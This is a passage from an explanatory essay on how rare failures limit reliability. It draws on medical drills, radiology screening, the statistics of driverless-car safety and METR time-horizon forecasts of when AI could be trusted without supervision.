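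Checklists helped much less in Swedish primary care, where emergencies are rarer. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues ran 100 simulations with 347 staff at 22 health centres (*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, 2021). One simulated patient was in a coma from low blood sugar, and another had a severe allergic reaction followed by cardiac arrest. Teams with checklists carried out no more of the necessary treatments than teams without them. They gave adequate treatment for low blood sugar sooner, after a median of 632 seconds instead of 756, but the other nine treatments were no faster. Even this one benefit may be due to chance, because ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result if checklists had no effect.

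The main obstacle was unfamiliar equipment. Staff used the adrenaline injector wrongly 28 of 37 times, often by leaving the cap on or holding it upside down. In 9 of 49 cases, they had trouble finding the sugar solution. A checklist can remind a nurse to give adrenaline, but it does not help much if the nurse has never handled the injector. The operating-room teams worked with their equipment every day, which may be why checklists helped them more.

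### Do drills improve results for patients?

Better performance in a simulator matters only if patients benefit. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. Pulling too hard can damage the nerves to the baby's arm. Midwives and doctors learn a set of manoeuvres to free the shoulder, as *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* explains.

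Southmead Hospital in Bristol began regular one-day emergency courses in 2000, with 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016) compares three four-year periods:

| Period | Cases of shoulder dystocia | Staff used a recommended manoeuvre | Babies with nerve injury at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1996–99 | 324 | 46.3% | 24 |
| Early training, 2001–04 | 262 | 92% | 6 |
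| Late training, 2009–12 | 562 | 99.8% | 7 |

The injury rate per case fell by about 83% between the first and last periods. Part of this fall may have occurred because training can lead staff to record milder cases that they would previously have ignored. The number of injured babies, which doesn't depend on how many cases staff record, fell from 24 to 7, or by about 71%, at a hospital with roughly 6,000 births a year.

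Pooled results show the same pattern with more uncertainty. *Interventions to decrease complications after shoulder dystocia* (Wagner, Bell and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies covering 428,552 deliveries. After training, nerve injuries fell from 12.1% to 5.7% of shoulder dystocia cases, but staff also diagnosed the condition more often. As a share of all births, injuries fell from 0.3% to 0.1%, but the margin of error included no improvement. Caesarean births also appeared to become more common, which could prevent some injuries even if staff handled the emergency no better.

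The evidence on lasting injury is mixed. Wagner and colleagues found two studies that followed babies for at least a year. One reported a large reduction, and the other found no clear change. More recently, MDedge (2022) summarised results from Helsinki, where doctors and midwives had weekly three-hour sessions. Permanent injuries fell from 0.05% to 0.02% of deliveries, although risk factors became more common.

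None of these before-and-after comparisons can rule out the effects of other changes in care. In a Dutch randomised trial, a single day of team training away from the hospital did not reduce the overall rate of obstetric complications. There is therefore better evidence for regular in-hospital practice of the exact manoeuvre staff will need than for an occasional general course.

### How quickly do skills fade?

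Few professionals get enough real cases to keep their skills fresh. In the last period studied at Southmead, shoulder dystocia occurred in about 1 birth in 43, so a midwife who attended 40 births a year would see about one case a year and have little chance to learn from mistakes. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* links poor adherence to crisis procedures with decaying skills and knowledge.

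Some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) found that airline pilots who rarely flew by hand could still control the aircraft well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing failed instruments. A yearly test of aircraft handling could therefore miss the skills that had faded most. In one study cited in the Ochsner review, simulation training improved the handling of shoulder dystocia for more than 12 months, so no single retraining interval suits every skill.

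Even brief practice can help. In the Swedish trial, teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first scenario. After receiving feedback and a chance to practise with their own equipment, they took a median of 96 seconds in the second. However, the two scenarios involved different emergencies, so the practice may not explain the whole improvement.

### Why people miss rare targets

Professionals who screen for rare dangers must instead stay alert through thousands of normal cases. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe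 trials* cites evidence that it also affects radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for road hazards.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening service. With these included, about 1% of the cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added cases in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

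People may miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that rarity mainly changes where people set their threshold, not how well they can tell targets from everything else. A change of threshold may not fully explain the radiologists' results, however. In the standard bell-curve model, a change that raised misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The difference is five of the 50 healthy cases, so chance may explain some of it, and the clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways.

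A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 30 have cancer. If the study's rates applied, radiologists reading as they did in the laboratory would find about 5 more cancers than if they read as they did in the clinic, but they would also raise about 700 more false alarms. Developers of an image classifier trained on imbalanced data face the same choice, but they can adjust the classifier's threshold directly, while a person's threshold is harder to change.

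Feedback can make the effect stronger. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed rare road hazards more often than common ones, but only when they were told after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which encourages people to expect nothing next time.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets, including having people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, but they also increased false alarms. This method works much like oversampling rare classes in training data. Adding test cases to a radiologist's normal work may not solve the problem either, since *Comparing Breast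 Screening Protocols* found that it was no better at catching cancers than having two people read each scan.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

The pilot experiments support training AI systems on many versions of an emergency instead of repeating a few. A developer can vary the lighting, the timing and the position of a fallen rider, much as the Dutch instructors varied engine failures. But the false-airspeed test suggests that practicing variations of one problem may do little to prepare a system for a different one.

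Casner's results also show why a good score on a familiar drill is weak evidence of readiness. Software cannot be startled, but its score is also weak evidence if developers train it on the same scenarios they use to test it. The equivalent of an unannounced drill is a scenario the developers have not seen, as in the *Fail2Drive* tests of driving models.

Written procedures help the people who support an AI system, as long as those people practise the procedures under realistic conditions. The Swedish trial suggests that the emergency exercises San Francisco wants for robotaxis should use the actual equipment, including the phone line that a fire crew would call.

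Aviation also learns from incidents in which nobody was hurt. Pilots and other staff can report them to a US database, where Diarra and colleagues found 4,361 reports that mention surprise. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes better reporting to legal protection for the data and a "just culture", in which organisations do not punish people for honest mistakes. Robotaxi companies file recall reports but do not disclose how often their cars need remote help, so one company cannot easily learn from another's near misses.

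### Where people and software differ

The pilots with varied practice needed only 14 short flights to cope with a new combination of failures, but they averaged more than 9,000 hours of flying experience. They already understood speed, lift and wind, and could relate the new aircraft to what they knew. People also bring knowledge from outside their profession. A driver who has never seen a rider lying in the road still knows that an injured person may be unable to move. Large-scale pretraining gives AI models some of this background, but they may not apply it reliably in an unfamiliar scene.

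Software can make up for some of this with far more practice. At the pace of the Dutch experiment, a pilot would need about 18 years of full-time work to fly a million practice runs, but a developer can run many simulations at once. Software also doesn't lose skills from lack of practice, though it can lose one suddenly when developers update it, as Waymo's cars did with school buses.

A hospital has to train each new midwife and keep repeating the course, whereas one update can correct a whole robotaxi fleet. But copies of a program also share its mistakes. If two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same cancer only 9% of the time. Two copies of a program that misses 30% will miss the same ones, so the second copy adds no protection. Real radiologists' errors are not fully independent, since some cancers are hard for everyone to see,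 but a second radiologist can still catch some cancers the first one missed. Using programs from different developers could restore part of this protection, though it would help less if they were trained on similar data, because the same rare cases might be missing from both.

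## How can anyone show that rare failures are under control?

Training can make a pilot or a program better at handling rare emergencies without showing how good either has become. Rarer failures take more evidence to rule out. For example, a developer might remove every dangerous fault from a car's software and still be unable to prove it, because a car with one deadly fault left could also drive for years without killing anyone.

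### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If a car has stopped correctly for 3,000 school buses in a row, its owner can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 stops. For fewer than about 30 trials, the approximation is too rough, and the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is needed instead.

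### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a fleet's rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

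Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer if the improvement is modest. If h is the human rate and r the cars' true rate, the required mileage is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the mileage.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
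|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Demonstrating a 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles, but a large improvement is far easier to demonstrate. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock use for human drivers, 580 million miles of driving would lead to about 6.3 deaths on average, while a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would average 1.3. Testers could conclude that the fleet was safer than human drivers if they saw no more than two deaths, which would happen in about 87% of tests of such a fleet.

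### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, so they would have fallen just short of RAND's minimum even with no deaths. The national rate is also a poor match for robotaxis on city streets, because it includes motorcycles, trucks and every type of road. Waymo has published its own benchmark for fatal crashes to use once it has enough miles.

Waymo has driven enough miles to measure more common outcomes, and chance cannot explain its large reductions in serious-injury crashes, injury crashes and airbag deployments. Some narrower reductions are not statistically significant. For example, airbags went off in 9 head-on crashes, compared with an expected 13, and in 19 crashes that followed an earlier collision, compared with an expected 30.

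Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in Austin or Atlanta. By the rule of three, its 21.1 million miles in Austin put the rate there below 0.14 per million miles, just under the human benchmark of 0.17. Its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta show only that the rate is below 0.35. The human benchmark there is 0.22, so Waymo's cars could still be worse than local drivers. The zeros could also change, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it has the police report.

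Waymo sought earlier evidence about deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it doesn't cover crashes that only software would cause.

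Safety evidence for a particular rare event depends on how often the fleet has encountered it. If a fallen rider appears once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars have encountered about 27. Even if they had handled all 27 safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10% per encounter.

### A medical trial of ordinary size

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, likewise applies the rule to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* gives an idea of how large a medical study can be. Its researchers thought that within two years they could recruit 1,250 patients who received methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. If none of them developed liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

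Suppose a diagnostic AI goes through a trial of the same size, and five of the 1,250 patients have a certain rare disease. Even if the AI recognises all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. The other 1,245 don't have the disease, so their results can only be used to measure false alarms. Showing a miss rate below 1% would require about 300 patients with the disease and no misses, and finding that many patients would take 120 years at this pace. Hospitals could pool their old cases instead, but those include only cases that a doctor eventually recognised, and the AI might do worse on the ones doctors missed.

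### Why updates and new cities weaken the evidence

These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Suppose a company replaces its driving software every six weeks and its fleet covers 4 million miles a week. Each version would then drive 24 million miles. With no serious-injury crashes, that would be enough to show a rate below Waymo's overall human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, but no version would drive the 275 million miles needed to make a similar claim about deaths.

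Waymo pools data from all its versions because splitting the data would make the results less certain. It notes that researchers often group different manufacturers' systems in studies of emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the newest release, because an update can introduce a new fault, as happened with the school-bus fault.

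Old evidence still has some value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a cautious way to calculate how much. In its example, a car drives in the same city, first in winter and then in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% sure for each season that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The method then calculates the lowest confidence, consistent with these beliefs, that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

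After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, so they replace only about 120 summer scenarios. Further winter driving would add less and less, because the result depends on how sure the assessor is that summer is no worse than winter. A company moving from Phoenix to a snowy city could hardly assume that the new conditions are no worse.

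### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but rare failures still require an enormous number of them. If a failure has probability p, then n trials produce about np failures, and chance varies that count by about √(np). The typical relative error is therefore

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 million samples. Being within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence would take nearly 400 million.

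Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations common in the test and then correcting for it. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely its situation is in real traffic, p(x), divided by how often the testers generate it, q(x):

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the tests that end in a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 100,000, and the driverless car crashes in 10% of those cases, so the true rate of such crashes is one in a million trips. Testers run 2,000 simulated trips, half of them with a dangerous cut-in, and see about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by (1/100,000) / (1/2) = 0.00002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or one in a million. This estimate is typically off by about 10%, the same as an estimate from 100 million ordinary trips.

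Real traffic is harder, because many vehicles move at once and testers don't know in advance which manoeuvres are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes an early method that produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved far more by training a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, while the rest of the traffic behaved normally. The network learned only from moments when a crash was possible, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

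On a simulated two-lane highway, the driverless car crashed about once in 6 million ordinary tests and once in 310 accelerated ones. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the team needed 190 million ordinary tests or about 91,000 accelerated ones, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in tests is smaller than the increase in crash frequency because the weights vary, so a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate the result. For the same reason, *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that the estimate may be inaccurate when testers can run only a few tests.

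Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the accelerated tests give the same answer on average as ordinary tests in the same simulated traffic. The estimates can still be wrong if that traffic differs from real traffic. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins really happen on 1 trip in 20,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

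A situation missing from the traffic model is assumed never to happen, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however deadly it is. Feng and colleagues list six groups of features that a full test should vary, but their study mainly covers two, moving vehicles and the shape of the road. The other four include weather and temporary changes to the road, which caused Waymo's trouble with floods and closed lanes.

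Some of the same researchers have since tried to correct the frequencies. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a traffic model can copy ordinary driving well and still produce the wrong number of crashes, because its data contain so few. They make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust the rate of these errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. An earlier version used five years of crash data from Michigan. Because these statistics describe crashes between human drivers, they can't be used to calibrate the model for a new kind of crash that happens only around driverless cars.

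### Safety cases

Since no company can drive enough miles before release to prove that its system is safe, developers also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's safety case starts from the goal of no unreasonable risk, divides the hazards into groups and sets a standard for each. The company says it checks every new release against these standards, and it treats its crash record as a later test of whether the process works. Published standards such as UL 4600 give methods for assessing a safety case.

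Much of the evidence comes from scenario tests. Liu and colleagues propose a driving exam in which an outside tester varies each scenario, for example by changing the distance and speed at which another car cuts in. The tester runs more of the difficult versions and skips those in which a crash is unavoidable. A car that passes every test receives a certificate with a stated level of confidence.

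That confidence depends on the assumption that a car which passes one version of a test will probably pass similar ones, but a neural network may pass one and fail another that is nearly the same. The cut-in test also doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes, because the other car keeps a constant speed. The share of scenarios passed is also not a crash rate, since a list of scenarios does not reflect how often each occurs, as *TeraSim* (2025) points out.

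The list can also focus too much on strange events. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A safety case therefore has to cover ordinary driving as well as rare events.

A scenario that nobody listed is the more serious weakness, because the argument can look complete without it. Liu and colleagues add free-running simulated traffic to their exam to uncover failures in unlisted scenarios, but it can reveal only those the simulator can produce. A company can also check each incident on the road against its list and use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much is still missing.

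Following up incidents also means testing whether the repair worked, and the rule of three is practical for this. Suppose a car used to fail at 1 in 200 school-bus stops. After an update, 600 stops without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and 6,000 would show that it had fallen at least tenfold. If the car failed once during the test, it would take about 950 stops, instead of 600, to show that the rate had fallen.

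## What does the long tail imply for forecasts of reliable general AI?

A safety case covers one system in one stated use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, so a forecast of its arrival covers thousands of uses, each with its own rare cases. Forecasters disagree about how long those cases will delay AGI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, said in October 2025 that AGI would take about a decade.

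### Self-driving forecasts in hindsight

People who expect a longer wait often point to self-driving cars. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the software. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. Waymo's fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026.

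Karpathy explained such delays as a "march of nines" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability. Each further nine, to 99%, 99.9% and beyond, takes about as much work as the first. By Karpathy's rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

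Adding nines of reliability at a steady pace can look like a slowdown, because the first nine raises the success rate by 90 percentage points, the second by 9 and the third by 0.9. Someone who extrapolates from the first stage will expect a finished product soon, although most of the work may remain.

The assumption that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work is also optimistic. On the learning curves described earlier, even a fairly favourable exponent of 0.5 means each tenfold cut in errors takes 100 times as much data. Each nine can take the same number of years only if developers keep multiplying their data or finding better methods.

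Koopman, who is more pessimistic than Karpathy about driving, thinks cars that drive without human help are "easily a decade away" from handling enough edge cases to be acceptably safe, if anyone can build them at all. He thinks companies have already conceded this by relying on remote assistants. Robotaxis with such help could spread much sooner, and Waymo's already have a far lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

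Both estimates of a decade are judgements. Karpathy said his came from intuition after about 15 years in the field, and Koopman gives no calculation. The missed dates also reflect more than the long tail. Karpathy says the cost of the cars and of operating them has also kept fleets small, and a company can miss a deadline because it runs out of money or patience.

### Why general AI could move faster than cars did

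Patel objected to the comparison because self-driving companies spent many years on basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from a pretrained model. Adapting such a model to a new line of work might therefore be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy accepted that purely digital work is far easier to change than anything physical, but doubted that pretrained models generalise as well as Patel assumed. Waymo's experience supports that doubt, since its software builds on a foundation model and still had trouble with floods and closed lanes.

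Results on paid work support the optimists. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the test came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% about a year later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Developers would not have needed to collect training data for each project, so the improvement looks like the broad transfer that self-driving software lacked.

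The same result is modest when counted in nines. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, about a fifth of the way to the first nine. The agents became useful for many more projects, but a client who accepted their work without checking it would still be disappointed more often than not.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). With cheaper models, the same budget buys more attempts at a task and more checking of each one, which improves reliability wherever checking can separate good attempts from bad ones.

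Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached roughly 12 hours within about seven weeks. By November the best models had reached about a work week, close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given only a 20% chance of exceeding.

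AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator where Cotra now works, compared Anthropic's recent progress with that between March 2024 and October 2025. On clearly defined tasks, the models were improving 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the increase. But the comparison was not a controlled experiment, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

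METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised pilot that points the same way. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to try to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight.

If each additional nine of reliability takes two years, three more take six years, and doubling the pace of research would cut that to three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as showing no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could plausibly slow progress later.

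This speed-up may help less with rare physical events. Faster research does not make a test fleet drive its 275 million miles any sooner or bring more patients with a rare disease to a clinic. It could improve simulators and reduce the number of real examples a model needs, but nobody has measured its effect on rare failures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found its clearest evidence of acceleration in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

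### How the required reliability changes the date

The time horizon that Cotra forecast is METR's best-known measure. METR usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, because that level is the easiest to estimate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert it to other success rates. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. If T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

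S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For p = 80% this gives about a third of T₅₀, and for p = 99% about 1/69.

METR's latest update came from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. When Ord wrote, the doubling time was seven months. If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives the following:

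| Success rate required | Longest task | Delay after the 50% horizon reaches the same length, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

Beyond a 99% success rate, each extra nine adds about two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster. The slower figure is close to Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, though this may be a coincidence. Two forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore differ by years because one means 50% success and the other means 99.9%.

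### Where the constant failure rate fits badly

Measured 80% horizons have fallen further and further below what the formula predicts:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 27 minutes | about 1.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 4.7 hours |

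METR later corrected its method, and its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks at the time included few long ones. But the gap in the table is still large enough to matter. At Opus 4.6's ratio of about 1 to 14, the 80% horizon would reach a given length nearly four doublings after the 50% horizon, compared with fewer than two in the model.

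Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, written in February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. An agent with k = 0.6 does better than the original constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. If its 50% horizon were 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes, instead of the 35 minutes the original model predicts.

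People have a still lower k, of about 0.37. In METR's early data, human testers completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) People may recover better from their mistakes during a long task, but the difference could also come from pooling testers of different ability.

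Even the revised curve may be a poor guide to high reliability. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. That is more than four doublings, so the choice of curve alone moves a forecast by about 16 months at the current pace, or 30 months at the older one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the short end of time-horizon estimates. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Giving an agent shorter tasks within that range would therefore do little to make it more reliable.

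METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 228 tasks would show only with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.3%.

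The same page describes a pattern closer to the long tail. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so many of its failures were reproducible. If 2% of tasks at every length were of kinds that an agent always fails, its success rate would never reach 99%, however short the tasks. Extrapolating from its 50% horizon would not reveal this limit.

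### From test tasks to real work

METR's usual tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that software can check, while real work is messier. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

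These figures also conflict with a constant failure rate. With a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed on about 21% of six-hour ones, but OpenAI found 35%. The agent's 80% horizon should also be about 52 minutes, but the figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

Naam contrasts those minutes with the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that extrapolating from benchmark scores would give for the best models. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and staff may have given the agents some tasks that nobody could complete as described. But other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and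 none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

AI performance varies widely even within one company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running its models. Models also lag on tasks that call for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Newer models have improved, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar".

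### Three forecasts that people often merge

Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from treating different milestones as one: AI that can do most tasks, AI that people can trust to make irreversible decisions alone, and AI that changes the economy. These could arrive at different times.

**AI that can do most tasks.** The long tail constrains this forecast least, because a model can perform most kinds of mental work at a professional level and still fail on a few per cent of cases, including the most dangerous ones. The 50% horizon and the Remote Labor Index measure progress towards this milestone, and both have risen fast enough to make Hassabis's and Legg's dates plausible. The tail matters more under Hassabis's stricter definition, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to cope with situations nobody has prepared for.

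**AI trusted without supervision where errors are irreversible.** The tail matters most for this milestone. As with the alarm thresholds for rare classes, the success rate needed depends on what an error costs. If a correct action saves $100 and a wrong one does $10 million of damage, letting the AI act alone is worthwhile only if it is right more than 99.999% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, with rare cases included in realistic proportions. A rapid rise in the 50% horizon is little help in predicting when a system will reach that success rate. Forecasts for this milestone should therefore be later and less certain, and they should differ by field, because a pharmacy and a power grid have different rare cases.

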